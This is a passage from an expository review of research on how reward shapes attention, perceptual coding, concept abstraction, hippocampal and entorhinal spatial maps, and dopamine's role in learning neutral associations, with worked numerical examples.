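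Capture that outlasts half a year seems to conflict with the PET study, where it disappeared within an hour. The learning rule for value suggests how both could happen. A learned value V changes only when the person meets the colour. Each unrewarded meeting gives a prediction error of −V, so after n meetings the value has fallen to:

V × (1 − α)ⁿ

Half a year without the task involves few relevant meetings, so the value hardly changes. In the PET study, the high-value colour appeared on a quarter of trials, or about 75 times in the first 300. With a learning rate α of just 0.03, 75 unrewarded meetings would reduce the value to about a tenth of what it was. A long delay therefore doesn't show that capture resists new evidence. (People do see red and green outside the laboratory, so the brain must also link the value to the setting to some extent.)

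Factors other than the amount of unrewarded exposure also matter. Milner, MacLean and Giesbrecht (2023), in *The persistence of value-driven attention capture is task-dependent*, trained people with one rewarded and one unrewarded target colour and tested them a week later. Across five experiments, whether capture persisted depended on the design of the task.

A cue can also keep capturing attention after the reward it predicts has lost its value. In a devaluation experiment, the researcher makes a reward less desirable after people have learned which cue predicts it. Garre-Frutos and colleagues cite several experiments in which people still attended to the cue. If they had recalculated its value from what they knew, they would have lost interest in it at once, so capture seems to depend on a stored estimate of value that isn't automatically updated when the relevant facts change.

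Instructions can still change capture quickly. In work by Le and colleagues, described by Garre-Frutos and colleagues, people learned which colour signalled the high reward and were then told that the pairings had reversed. The capture effect disappeared, even though they got no further feedback on individual trials from which to learn the new pairings.

If capture depended only on what people currently believed, the newly valuable colour should have caused the longer delay, whereas the instruction should have made no difference if only past experience mattered. Perhaps both contribute. Suppose stored experience and explicit knowledge each add 7 milliseconds to the delay. Telling people that the rewards have stopped would remove the effect of knowledge and leave 7 milliseconds. Telling them that the pairings have reversed would make the effect of knowledge negative, so the total would be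 7 − 7 = 0. This would explain why capture can persist after rewards end but disappear after a reversal, though no one has measured the two effects separately.

### Do people have to know what the colours mean?

Researchers have often described this kind of learning as implicit, meaning that people acquire it without realising what predicts the reward. The usual evidence is that people who can't say which colour was paired with the larger reward show about as much attentional capture as those who can. Le Pelley and colleagues found capture even in people who seemed unaware of the pairings.

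Garre-Frutos and colleagues doubt this evidence. People in that experiment answered the awareness questions after 1,728 trials spread over three days, so some may have noticed the pairings early and forgotten them. When experimenters explain the pairings in advance, capture can appear after only 40 trials. Sorting people by an unreliable test also creates a statistical problem, because some of those it labels unaware will know the pairings.

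Their own first experiment left out the usual explanation of which colour went with which reward. A circle in either colour distracted the 82 participants as usual, but the high-value colour delayed them only 1.4 milliseconds more than the low-value colour, a difference no larger than chance would produce. Fewer than half correctly judged that the high-value colour had earned them more points.

In the second experiment, people were randomly assigned to be told about the colour-reward pairings or not, and 162 of them were included in the analysis. The instructed group learned that one colour marked "bonus" trials worth ten times as many points, and had to pass a short quiz about it. The high-value colour delayed them by an extra 14.7 milliseconds. In the other group, the extra delay was 3.9 milliseconds, which wasn't significant (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 10). The difference between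 the groups was significant (p = 0.010).

These delays are differences between the high-value and low-value colours. In the original 2011 experiment, that difference was 8 milliseconds, not 16, and participants hadn't been told about the pairings. The uninstructed result is compatible with an effect of that size, so it doesn't contradict the original finding. However, instructions do make a large difference in this version of the task.

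The team also combined 59 comparisons from experiments based on Le Pelley's design. They measured each effect by dividing the average delay by the standard deviation of the delays across people, so an average of 10 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 20 would be an effect of 0.5. The effect was 0.51 overall and 0.17 without instructions, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.31 for the latter. A Bayesian analysis of the uninstructed experiments, which weighs the evidence for and against an effect, moderately favoured no effect. The effect in those experiments increased with the number of training trials, which could mean that people learn slowly without instructions or that longer training gives more of them time to notice the pattern.

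However, awareness may not be the direct cause. Within each group of the second experiment, people who estimated the pairings more accurately did not show significantly more capture. But these estimates seem to be a poor measure of what people knew, so they could easily hide a real relationship. The high-value colour earned roughly 90% of the points, yet the instructed people, who had just passed a quiz about the tenfold bonus, estimated its share at 68% on average.

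Instructions might also work by making people pay attention to colour. The 2026 experiment by Garre-Frutos and colleagues tested this in 153 people, none of whom knew about the pairings in advance. On 12 to 24 of the 288 trials, the letter R appeared just after the reward feedback. One group then had to report the colour of the distractor they had just seen, and the other had to report which side of the screen it had been on. Both groups saw the same kinds of display and earned points by the same rule.

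The high-value colour slowed responses by an extra 10.4 milliseconds in the colour group and 1.2 milliseconds in the location group. A coloured distractor of either kind slowed both groups by similar amounts, so people in the location group still attended to it, but the high-value colour drew no measurable extra attention from them. The groups also did not differ significantly in their knowledge of the pairings. In both groups, people who knew more showed more capture, so attention to colour and awareness of the pairings seem to contribute separately to capture.

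The evidence for the difference between the groups isn't strong. The team had preregistered a one-sided test, which was reasonable given their prediction, and it gave p = 0.025. A two-sided test would have given p = 0.05, right at the usual threshold. After they adjusted for awareness, the one-sided p-value was 0.037, which would not be significant in a two-sided test.

If the result holds, it may explain why the first experiments found capture without instructions. Their training made red and green the targets, so people had to attend to colour on every trial. In Le Pelley's design, colour is always irrelevant to the search, and people who don't know about the bonus have little reason to notice the colour. Failing and Theeuwes's results fit either explanation. According to Garre-Frutos and colleagues, the pair found capture in four experiments with instructions but not in a fifth without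 them. In a sixth, with fewer distractor colours, only people who had worked out the pairings showed capture.

What a person is attending to, and perhaps what they know, therefore limits which features in view gain value when a reward arrives. This broadly agrees with the network models in which attention determines which synapses a reward signal can change.

### Does capture change representation or only priority?

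Attention and reward are hard to separate in the laboratory, a problem John Maunsell raised in 2004 in *Neural representations of cognitive state: Reward or attention?* Experimenters usually get an animal to attend to something by rewarding it for doing so. To study reward, they make one option more valuable, and the animal probably attends to that option more. In both cases, a neuron that fires more for the better-rewarded stimulus could be signalling its value or showing the effect of attention.

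In capture experiments, people try to ignore a previously rewarded colour, so the delay it causes can't come from a deliberate decision to attend to it for the sake of reward. It remains unclear what reward has changed in the brain. Reward may have changed the representation of the colour, so that the visual cortex responds to it more strongly or distinguishes its shades more finely. Or it may have changed only the colour's priority, meaning its chance of being selected for further processing.

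*From learned value to sustained bias* describes a model in which several influences meet in a priority map, which represents the location that attention is most likely to select next. In a simple version, each location gets a score:

priority = salience + relevance to the current goal + history

Suppose a red circle scores 1 for salience, 0 for relevance and 0 for history, and a diamond that the person is looking for scores 1 + 3 + 0 = 4. Rewarding red might raise the circle's history score to 2 and its total to 3. The diamond still usually draws the person's attention, but if the scores vary randomly from moment to moment, the circle will draw it more often than before. The higher score does not by itself make the person better at telling red from orange.

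A direct test would measure how well people distinguish similar shades of red before and after training, while controlling where they attend. The capture experiments used colours that anyone with normal colour vision can tell apart, and they measured speed, so they can't detect whether people get better at distinguishing similar shades.

Brain scans give some evidence for both possibilities. The review *Selection history* describes experiments in which formerly rewarded stimuli produced activity in higher visual areas and in the intraparietal sulcus, a region that may hold a priority map. The rewards had ended by then, so the activity wasn't a response to the prospect of money. Itthipuripat, Vo and colleagues (2019), in *Value-driven attentional capture enhances distractor representations in early visual cortex*, found an effect at earlier stages of vision too. But attention itself strengthens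 responses in the visual cortex, so a stronger response to a distractor that has just captured attention may result from the capture and disappear when attention moves on.

The theory behind the PET studies is that dopamine release in the striatum during learning alters how visual and parietal areas represent the rewarded stimulus, and that these changes later bias attention. In support, Anderson and colleagues cite a brain-imaging experiment in which activity in visual and related areas when people received a reward differed according to the colour that had preceded it. This difference could allow the reward to strengthen the representation of that colour in particular. The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment shows only that these areas carried the necessary information, not that their later responses changed as a result.

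Arsenault and Vanduffel's experiment with striped patterns is better evidence of a change in representation, because the monkeys' steady performance on the colour task suggests that the paired stripes weren't drawing their attention. No human capture experiment has a comparable control. So far, the capture experiments show that reward changes what gets priority in people's attention, but not whether it also changes what their visual cortex can distinguish.

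### How priority affects later learning

Even if reward changes only attentional priority, it can affect what a person learns. Suppose someone divides 100 glances between two unfamiliar objects, and each glance removes 5% of the remaining error in their knowledge of that object. With 50 glances each, about 8% of the original error is left for both. If one object has a colour that once earned money and gets 60 of the glances, its error falls to 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The other object gets 40 glances, and its error is still about 13%. The person ends up knowing the object with the rewarded colour much better, even though the learning rule is the same for both objects and doesn't include reward.

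This is an indirect form of the shaping claim. A world model that learns purely by predicting its input would have the same bias if the learner's values determined where it looked. This doesn't require dopamine in the visual cortex or neurons that carry both facts and values. But the bias shrinks with experience, unlike one caused by a change in the learning rule. After 1,000 glances, divided between the two objects in the same proportions, the person would know both almost perfectly.

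The gap can last if the person stops looking at one of the objects altogether, because they may never find out if it later becomes the better one. Garre-Frutos and colleagues mention recent proposals that capture biases which information people sample, and that this in turn affects their decisions. The delays measured in the laboratory last only a fraction of a second, which is too short to show how strong this bias is in ordinary life, where people choose what to look at over much longer periods.

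Results from the location group in the 2026 experiment show more directly that attention affects later learning, although this learning concerned how strongly a colour draws attention, not factual knowledge. Participants in that group saw the coloured circles and received the points, but reporting the side of the screen gave them no reason to keep the colour in mind, and the high-value colour gained no measurable power to draw their attention. Earlier reward can direct attention to a feature, and attention then affects whether that feature becomes linked to the next reward. A colour rewarded early might therefore keep an advantage over an equally valuable one. Researchers could test this by making two colours equally valuable, rewarding one of them first, and measuring whether people take longer to learn the value of the other.

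## Do concepts and mental maps form around reward?

A brain has a limited number of neurons, and their responses are noisy, so it can't represent every difference in the world equally well. Representing one distinction more precisely leaves less precision for others. To get as much reward as possible, a learner should therefore favour the distinctions on which reward depends, even if it represents others poorly.

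Suppose a learner has 12 units of precision to share between the colour and the smell of fruit. The more units a feature gets, the less reward the learner loses through mistakes about it:

loss = a/n₁ + b/n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the units for colour and smell, and a and b are the stakes, or how much reward depends on each feature. If the stakes are 9 for colour and 1 for smell, an even split loses 9/6 + 1/6 = 1.67. The best split is 9 units for colour and 3 for smell, which loses 9/9 + 1/3 = 1.33. (Precision should follow the square root of the stakes, so nine times the stakes earns three times the units.)

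Suppose the stakes swap, perhaps because the learner moves to a forest where ripe and unripe fruit look alike. If it keeps the old split, its loss is 1/9 + 9/3 = 3.11, whereas moving units from colour to smell would bring the loss back to 1.33. An even split would give a loss of 1.67. Compared with an even split, specialising lowered the loss by 0.33 while the stakes stayed the same and raised it by 1.44 once they changed. The penalty shrinks as capacity grows. With 120 units divided in the same proportions, the swap raises the loss only from 0.13 to 0.31.

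Reward shapes this learner's representations, although none of its units has to encode value. More capacity would reduce the penalty, but *The evolution of lossy compression* (2017) points out that perception uses an organism's energy and effort, so evolution has to balance that use against the harm of confusing one state of the environment with another.

### Codes for accuracy and codes for reward

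Stakes can also vary within a single feature. Suppose an animal often chooses between two fruits by size. If every correct choice earned the same reward, the best code would give each size resolution in proportion to how often it occurs, because most comparisons involve common sizes. But if the animal eats the fruit it picks, it loses more from a mistake when the two fruits differ more in size. The animal represents common sizes finely enough to confuse only near neighbours, but its coarser code for rare sizes lets it confuse fruits that differ a lot. *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* (2020) derives the best code for this case, in which resolution is proportional to frequency raised to the power 2/3. A size eight times as common as another then gets four times the resolution, rather than the eight times it would get if every correct choice earned the same reward.

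*Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (Schaffner, Bao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people switch between these two codes. Participants saw two striped patches and chose the one whose stripes were closer to diagonal. In the accuracy condition, every correct choice earned 15 Swiss francs. In the reward condition, the chosen patch paid from 1 franc for horizontal or vertical stripes up to 46 francs for a perfect diagonal. Average earnings were nearly equal, and both conditions used the same mix of orientations, in which horizontal and vertical stripes were about 3.4 times as common as diagonal ones. Under the two-thirds rule, resolution for horizontal and vertical stripes should be about 3.4 times that for diagonal ones in the accuracy condition, but only about 2.2 times in the reward condition.

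In the first experiment, 25 people trained in both conditions on different days. Their accuracy on near-diagonal stripes improved more in the reward condition than in the accuracy condition. The team then fitted a model with one parameter for overall sensitivity and another for how closely precision follows frequency. In the reward condition, overall sensitivity stayed the same but precision followed frequency less closely, as the theory predicts.

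Before and after training, people also had to reproduce the orientation of a single patch, with no choice to make. After reward training, their settings became more consistent for diagonal stripes relative to horizontal and vertical ones. A second experiment trained 61 new people on patches in only the upper or only the lower half of the screen. In the reward group, the change appeared only in the half where they had trained. This suggests that the change occurs at an early stage of vision, where each neuron responds to a small part of the visual field. A new habit of judgement would probably have spread to the whole screen.

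The evidence from the reproduction task is fairly weak. Each of the main effects is about 1.7 or 1.8 times its stated uncertainty, so a two-sided test would probably not have reached the usual significance threshold. Schaffner and colleagues recorded no brain activity in these experiments, and they accept that temporary changes in attention could produce such a shift without lasting changes in connections.

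Diagonal stripes were also the rarest and the best paid, so people may simply have looked more carefully at whatever paid well. The theory instead predicts that precision depends on how much reward is lost by confusing two stimuli, not on how much each one is worth. When the team simulated a case in which stimuli in the middle of the range paid most, the best code was less precise near the middle, where similar stimuli pay almost the same and confusing them loses little reward. A similar test in people could distinguish between the two explanations.

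The team also studied a learner whose perception can't adapt. They trained an artificial network with a narrow sensory stage to make accurate choices, froze that stage, and retrained the rest of the network for reward. It earned less reward than a network whose sensory stage could change. Making the later stages larger didn't help, because they couldn't recover information the sensory stage had discarded, but unfreezing that stage eliminated the shortfall. The result depends on the sensory stage being narrow, just as the penalty in the fruit example depends on having only 12 units. *Rational inattention in mice* (2022) considers a second limit, the precision of later decision circuits, so poor choices alone aren't enough to identify which stage caused them.

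### Learning which features matter

The fruit example assumed that the learner knows the stakes, but most learners have to discover them. An object may have one of three colours, one of three shapes and one of three textures, which makes 27 possible objects. Learning a value for each would take a long time. Niv and colleagues (2015) explained people's choices with a model that instead learns a weight for each of the nine features and adds up the weights of the features an object has. *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* (2024) includes a version in which attention multiplies each weight:

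V(S) = a₁w(f₁) + a₂w(f₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the object's features, such as red and square, the w's are their learned weights, and the a's are the shares of attention that colour and shape receive. Attention can also affect learning, in which case each weight changes by α × a × δ, where δ is the reward prediction error.

Suppose a learner gives colour 0.8 of its attention and shape 0.2, with all weights at 0 and α = 0.5. It chooses a red square and receives a reward of 1. The weight for red rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, and the weight for square rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. The learner now values a red circle at 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and a blue square at 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. After a single reward, a matching colour adds sixteen times as much value as a matching shape, although nothing about the reward favoured colour. If shape determines reward, the learner must receive less reward than expected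 from several red objects before it can correct this.

Leong and colleagues (2017) tested this idea by measuring people's attention with eye tracking and brain scans while they learned which features predicted reward. Attention affected both the values people used to choose and the values they updated afterwards, and the outcomes affected what people attended to next. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* describes the same two-way influence. In Niv's experiment, a network of parietal and frontal areas that controls attention seemed to select the relevant features.

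The pattern may differ between species. *Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task* notes that Leong's participants favoured the relevant category throughout learning, but reports quite different patterns of attention in animals. It inferred attention from the animals' choices, one day at a time, whereas Leong measured it directly, so the methods may explain some of the difference. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (2025) applies Leong's models to rats and measures their attention by their head movements.

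These models explain how reward determines which features count towards value, but they don't imply that the brain stops representing the others. A person who ignores shape when choosing can still see that an object is square, and may be able to recall its shape later.

### Concepts built for a purpose

If a feature never affects reward, a learner can save effort by treating objects that differ only in that feature as the same. *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* (Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) studied this kind of abstraction in 33 people. Participants saw Pac-Man-like characters that varied in colour, mouth direction and stripe orientation, with two versions of each feature. They had to learn which of two fruits each character preferred. In each block of trials, the preference depended on only two of the three features. Participants knew that one feature was irrelevant,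 but not which one.

A learner that tracks all three features has 2³ = 8 kinds of character to learn about, while one that ignores the irrelevant feature has 2² = 4. After 20 trials, the first learner has seen each kind 2.5 times on average, and the second has seen each kind five times. The four-kind learner matched people's choices better in 212 of 449 blocks, and did so more often with practice. Most people's choices fitted the eight-kind learner in their first block and the four-kind learner in their last.

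However, the four-kind learner starts every block with the irrelevant feature already excluded, so it can't explain how people learned which feature to ignore. Cortese and colleagues also built a model that runs several learners at once and relies most on those that predict reward best. This model offers an explanation, but they acknowledge that it fit people's choices less well than the simpler learners did.

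Brain scans suggested a role for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe whose activity tracks the value people expect from their options. Its activity was more closely linked to activity in the visual cortex when people expected high value from their choice, and people with a stronger link learned faster. Scans can't establish which region influenced the other, or whether value helped people find the right abstraction.

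The team therefore ran a second experiment that attached reward directly to a representation. Twenty-two of the participants lay in a scanner and tried to make a disc on a screen grow, earning up to 3,000 yen a session. They didn't know that the disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for one feature of the characters. After two sessions, they did 16 more blocks of the fruit task outside the scanner. The four-kind learner was the better match in 123 of 176 blocks (70%) when the rewarded feature was relevant to the rule, and in 90 of 176 (51%) when it was irrelevant.

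This is good evidence that the training changed how people learned, since the difference appeared within the same people and depended on the feature. It is weaker evidence that reward caused the change, because participants repeatedly produced the target pattern as well as being paid for it, and no comparison group produced it without pay. The team also didn't measure whether the visual cortex later represented the feature more precisely. The feature may have drawn more attention, as once-rewarded colours do in experiments on attentional capture. If so, it should have interfered in blocks where it was irrelevant. Abstraction was lower in those blocks than in the same people's earlier ones, but the drop wasn't significant (p = 0.12).

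In Cortese's task, the relevant features also helped people earn money. *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino, 2021) separated usefulness from ordinary value. Thirty people imagined that they had crashed on a desert island and had to use 120 everyday items either to light a fire or to anchor a boat. A wooden chair, for example, burns well but makes a poor anchor. People's ratings of usefulness for the two goals were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.12), and neither was closely related to what they thought the items would sell for.

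The next day, the team scanned people while they imagined using each item for one goal or the other. They measured the difference between two items' brain activity patterns as 1 minus their correlation, and checked whether it grew with the difference in usefulness. If someone rates a wooden chair 9 for burning, a broom 8 and a metal chair 1, the patterns for the wooden chair and the broom should be similar, and the metal chair's should differ from both. Several prefrontal areas showed this relationship, including the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex. The patterns followed usefulness for the current goal, but not monetary value or usefulness for the other goal.

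Castegnetti and colleagues contrast these areas with the sensory cortex, where each item's activity pattern stayed similar whatever the goal. But they also found patterns that varied with an item's usefulness in the lingual and fusiform gyri and the inferotemporal cortex, which process what people see. These regions may therefore represent both an object's identity and its usefulness. Schaffner and colleagues reanalysed scans from a study in which people switched between survival goals for the same items, and they report changes as early as V1 and its neighbouring areas. They add that these early areas may still have represented what the items looked like.

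The island items provided no real warmth or safety, so an imagined goal was enough to change how the brain grouped them. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (2019) reports a related finding about choice. Across four studies, people were asked to pick either the best or the worst item from a set. Their decision speed depended on how well the options fitted the instruction, not on how rewarding they were. Activity in the brain's value network also tracked how well the chosen item fitted the instruction, although it reflected the total reward on offer too.

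People can learn what is relevant from instructions, but a laboratory rat has to learn it from experience, and food is often the best evidence it gets. Reward may therefore influence an animal's concepts mainly by teaching it which distinctions are useful. Experiments on mental maps can test this, because researchers can make a place useful for getting food without putting food there.

### Grid cells near food

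Two kinds of neuron help animals map their surroundings. A place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in a particular spot. A grid cell in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fires in many spots, which together form a regular lattice of triangles across the floor. Each area where a cell fires is called a field. Because the lattice is regular, many researchers thought that it measured distance the same way everywhere.

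*Goals and Rewards Redraw the Brain's Map of the World* (Nautilus, 2019) describes two experiments from 2019 that challenged this idea. Lisa Giocomo's group at Stanford recorded from rats while they searched for randomly scattered food, and again after the rats had learned that one spot sometimes provided a large reward. The fields of the grid cells moved closer to that spot, the whole lattice rotated, and the cells fired more near the reward. The group's paper, *Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps*, reports that researchers could then work out the rat's position near the reward more accurately from its neural activity.

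Charlotte Boccara, Jozsef Csicsvari and colleagues had rats explore a board with many holes, first without food, then while learning where three rewards lay, and finally without food again. Fields shifted towards where the rewards had been, and those that started closest moved furthest. While the rats were learning, their brains seemed to switch rapidly between the old map and the new one.

In both experiments, the place that mattered for the task was also the place where the rat ate. LaChance, Gross and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation*. Four rats learned to enter an unmarked zone, 15 centimetres square, in an arena 120 centimetres square. Each entry scattered pellets at random across the floor. The rats clearly knew where the zone was, since they visited it much more than matching zones in the other three quarters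 of the arena. But the 81 grid cells recorded from three of the rats had no more fields there than elsewhere, and neither they nor the other map-like cells fired more when the rats were in the zone.

The zone was relevant to the task and had value in that it predicted reward, but neither was enough to distort the map. LaChance and colleagues suggest that cells in Giocomo's experiment may have fired more near the goal because the rats expected food there. Their task had one fixed goal for weeks and highly variable routes, whereas Boccara's rats ran stereotyped paths between food sites that changed daily, which could explain why their results differ from Boccara's. Giocomo's experiment is a closer comparison because it also used a single permanent goal. With cells from only three rats, the team might have missed a small distortion. They also had no recordings of the same rats foraging freely,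 so they couldn't test whether the map had become more accurate near the zone.

### Place cells and dopamine

The evidence from place cells is just as mixed. *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals* (2019) lists studies in which place fields crowded around goals and others in which they didn't, and found that place cells did not respond to a goal's value. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* warns that a goal also changes where an animal goes, which way it faces and how fast it runs. A map may therefore change because the animal has sampled its surroundings differently.

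In *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* (2025), 11 mice ran along a track that looked the same while researchers moved the reward. On average, 21% of place cells kept their firing fields at the same position on the track, and only 5% had fields that followed the reward. Another 16% had fields far from the reward that also moved, and others gained or lost a field. Moving the reward changed much more of the map than the area around the reward, but a substantial part stayed fixed.

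An intervention provides better evidence that reward signals cause some of these changes. In *Reward expectation extinction restructures and degrades CA1 spatial maps*, Krishnan, Heer and colleagues (2022) recorded from CA1, in the hippocampus, while mice learned to stop expecting a reward. The mice stayed engaged with their surroundings, but their place fields no longer clustered around the reward site. More fields moved, and the cells fired less consistently from trial to trial. While the mice still expected reward, activity in dopamine axons from the ventral tegmental area rose as they approached the reward site. When the team inhibited the dopamine neurons, most of the same changes occurred.

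So dopamine seems to help keep the map reliable as well as concentrate it around food. This is more than a shift in attention, because a less consistent map carries less information about where the animal is. The crowding vanished once the mice stopped expecting reward, whereas the enlarged area of auditory cortex in the 2001 rat experiment was still there a day after training, under anaesthesia. Inhibiting the neurons might also have made the mice less alert or motivated, so the effect on the map could have been indirect.

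### Goals and the human map

In *Goal-seeking compresses neural codes for space in the human hippocampus*, Muhle-Karbe, Sheahan and colleagues (2023) looked for similar effects in people. In the scanner, 27 participants moved a figure through four rooms arranged in a square, two of which held hidden rewards. A picture at the start of each trial showed whether the rewards were in the same row or the same column, but not which row or column. For example, a person who found a reward in the north-east room under the column cue could work out that the other was in the south-east room. For part of each trial, a computer moved the figure off course so that people visited all the rooms about equally under both cues.

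The hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex represented rooms as more alike if the cue linked them. Under the column cue, north and south rooms had similar activity patterns, and under the row cue, east and west rooms did. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues explain this compression with a model in which the brain represents the current room and the intended one together. In a simplified version, north is at 1 and south is at 0:

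position in the code = (1 − w) × current room + w × goal

With w = 0.3, a person in the north room heading south is at 0.7, and a person in the south room heading north is at 0.3. The two rooms are 0.4 apart instead of 1. East and west remain 1 apart, because the journey doesn't go between them.

The person's plan explains this result better than reward changing the map does. Neither cue made a particular room more likely to hold a reward, so no room should have gained more value than the others. The compression was also absent before people had checked the first room, when they couldn't yet know where to go. People with stronger compression in the hippocampus more often chose the correct direction first, though a correlation of 0.43 among 27 people is imprecise. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues add that compression may occur only when goals change from trial to trial and people have to keep them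 apart.

Parietal areas still represented the four rooms roughly in their real layout, a square, even though the hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex compressed them. A distorted map in one region therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the person knows less about the world.

*Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* (2023) reports that goals altered grid-like brain signals while people searched a space of concepts rather than a room. *Effect of reward on electrophysiological signatures of grid cell population activity* (Wang and Wang, 2021) found that a grid-like signal in people with epilepsy carried information about rewards as they navigated. Both studies measured the combined activity of many cells, so they can't show whether individual grid fields moved.

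Reward can also affect which facts people remember. In *Retroactive and graded prioritization of memory by reward* (2018), people moved through a maze, saw an object in each square and were later unexpectedly asked to put the objects back. Reward influenced how accurately they remembered the locations of objects they had seen before receiving it. They had no reason to attend more to those objects at the time, so the reward must have acted on memories that had already begun to form. This is more direct evidence that reward shapes representations than the compression result, because it concerns what people know and not just how their brains represent a plan.

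### Can the brain keep places and goals apart?

Loren Frank, a neuroscientist not involved in the two 2019 grid-cell studies, told Nautilus that the brain has no "pure" map of space free of relevance and reward. The recordings support this for many individual cells. But a population of cells that respond to both place and goal can still represent them separately if place and goal change the population's activity in directions at right angles to each other, as location and value did in the example of two hypothetical neurons responding to a tone.

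Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, studied rats that ran through one maze with different sets of goals. The goals changed activity in the hippocampus mostly along directions at right angles to those that represented place, so the maps for different goals stayed aligned. When the team silenced the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that also carried the goal signal, the representations of the goals in the hippocampus became less distinct.

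Separate inputs may help to keep spatial and reward information apart. Issa, Radvansky and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral entorhinal cortex subpopulations represent experiential epochs surrounding reward*, found different groups of neurons in the lateral entorhinal cortex for approaching a goal, leaving it and consuming a reward. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex. When the researchers moved the reward, the lateral groups adjusted immediately, and inhibiting the lateral region disrupted learning of the new location. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026) models how reward-related signals from this region make place fields cluster around rewards, so separate inputs could still produce a mixed map.

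These findings weaken the inference from mixing to inseparability, because they suggest that a rat's goals can change while its map stays much the same. But Golipour and colleagues changed which places the rats sought, not how much they wanted the food. A stricter test would record the same cells while the rats were hungry and again once they were full, and check whether the map stayed aligned and equally reliable.

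## Does dopamine report only value?

Several of the experiments on sensory maps stimulated dopamine neurons without giving the animals food, so they are evidence about reward only if dopamine signals reward. If the same neurons also fire when something surprising but worthless happens, animals could need dopamine to learn even neutral facts. In the 2001 rat experiment, more cortex may then have come to respond to the tone because it was paired with a signal to learn, rather than because it had become valuable.

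A value-neutral prediction error is a mismatch between what a learner expected and what happened, when both were worth the same. The reward prediction error (δ) does not measure such mismatches. If a rat expects a tone but sees a light, and neither has any value to it, δ is 0 even though the rat's prediction was wrong.

### Knowledge that stays hidden until there is food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik showed in 1930 that rats learn things they have no immediate use for. *Tell me why* describes their experiment, in which three groups of hungry rats ran through a maze. One group found food at the end from the first day and got steadily faster. Another never found any and improved little. The third first found food on the eleventh day, then caught up with the first group and overtook it. Those rats had probably been learning the layout all along but had little reason to hurry. Psychologists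 call this latent learning.

*Tell me why* points out that the first ten days weren't entirely unrewarded, because getting out of the maze was itself a small reward. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* cites an experiment by Karn and Munn in which the kind of early experience rats had with a maze affected how well they later learned to find food there.

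Animals can also release dopamine when there is no food. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, found that new, neutral cues trigger dopamine release in mice, and that the response fades to nothing as the cues become familiar. A new maze might well trigger dopamine release too, as might the corridors in Zhong's experiment. Testing whether learning without reward needs dopamine therefore requires interfering with the dopamine.

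### Linking two neutral cues

Sensory preconditioning is a smaller and more controllable version of latent learning. The experimenter plays a rat two neutral cues, say a click and then a buzz, with no reward. Later the buzz alone leads to food. If the rat then looks for food when it hears the click, it must have linked the click to the buzz before either had any value.

Melissa Sharpe, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues, most of them at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), used this procedure in 2017 to test whether dopamine helps to form the link. Their first experiment needed a situation in which rats would normally fail to learn, so that added dopamine could make a difference. They created one by making the second cue unsurprising. On the first day, rats experienced cue A followed by cue X 16 times. On the second day, a new cue, C, sometimes accompanied A, and X followed as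 usual. A rat that already expects X because of A has nothing left for C to explain. In the simplest model of this, the link from C to X changes by:

Δ(C→X) = α × (1 − prediction from A − prediction from C)

If A already predicts X perfectly, the bracket is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, and the rat learns nothing about C. The equation has the same form as the one for learning values, but it has no reward term.

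Eighteen of the rats had dopamine neurons that responded to light. On trials with C, the team shone light on these neurons for two seconds as X began, which might stand in for the missing surprise. Another new cue, D, also appeared with A before X, but on those trials the light came two or three minutes later. Then, for four days, sugar pellets followed X. Finally, the team presented C and D alone, without food, and counted how often the rats checked the food cup. The 18 rats checked it more during C than during D (p = 0.006). Another 19 control rats, whose dopamine neurons did not respond to light, checked it about equally during both cues.

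The results so far also fit a value account. A burst of dopamine at the start of X could have given value to C directly, and a rat might check the cup whenever it meets a valuable cue. To test this, the team made the pellets less desirable. Five of the light-sensitive rats ate pellets just before an injection that made them ill, and five others ate them about six hours after the same injection. The rats that had come to associate the pellets with illness then checked the cup less during C (p = 0.031). The team had never paired C with illness or pellets, so a value stored with C should not have changed. These rats seem to have reasoned from C to X, and from X to pellets they no longer wanted, though five rats per group is a small sample.

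The second experiment asked whether rats normally need dopamine for this. Seventeen rats had dopamine neurons that light could silence. They experienced A followed by X and B followed by Y, 12 times each, and the light silenced the neurons from half a second before B ended until two seconds into Y. After both X and Y had led to pellets, the rats spent less time in the food cup during B than during A. The 24 control rats showed no significant difference. (The paper gives p = 0.012 for the silenced rats, but the test statistic beside it implies about 0.03.)

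I would put less weight on this experiment than on the first if it stood alone.

Silencing dopamine neurons mimics the drop in their firing after a disappointment, so B might have acquired a negative value while its link to Y remained intact. Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, provide evidence against this. They gave rats drugs that block D1 or D2 receptors before pairing two neutral cues, and later paired one of the cues with a mild shock. The drugs weakened the rats' fear of the other cue. If low dopamine had made that cue unpleasant, the rats should have feared it more. But the drugs acted on the whole body, so they may also have made the rats less attentive.

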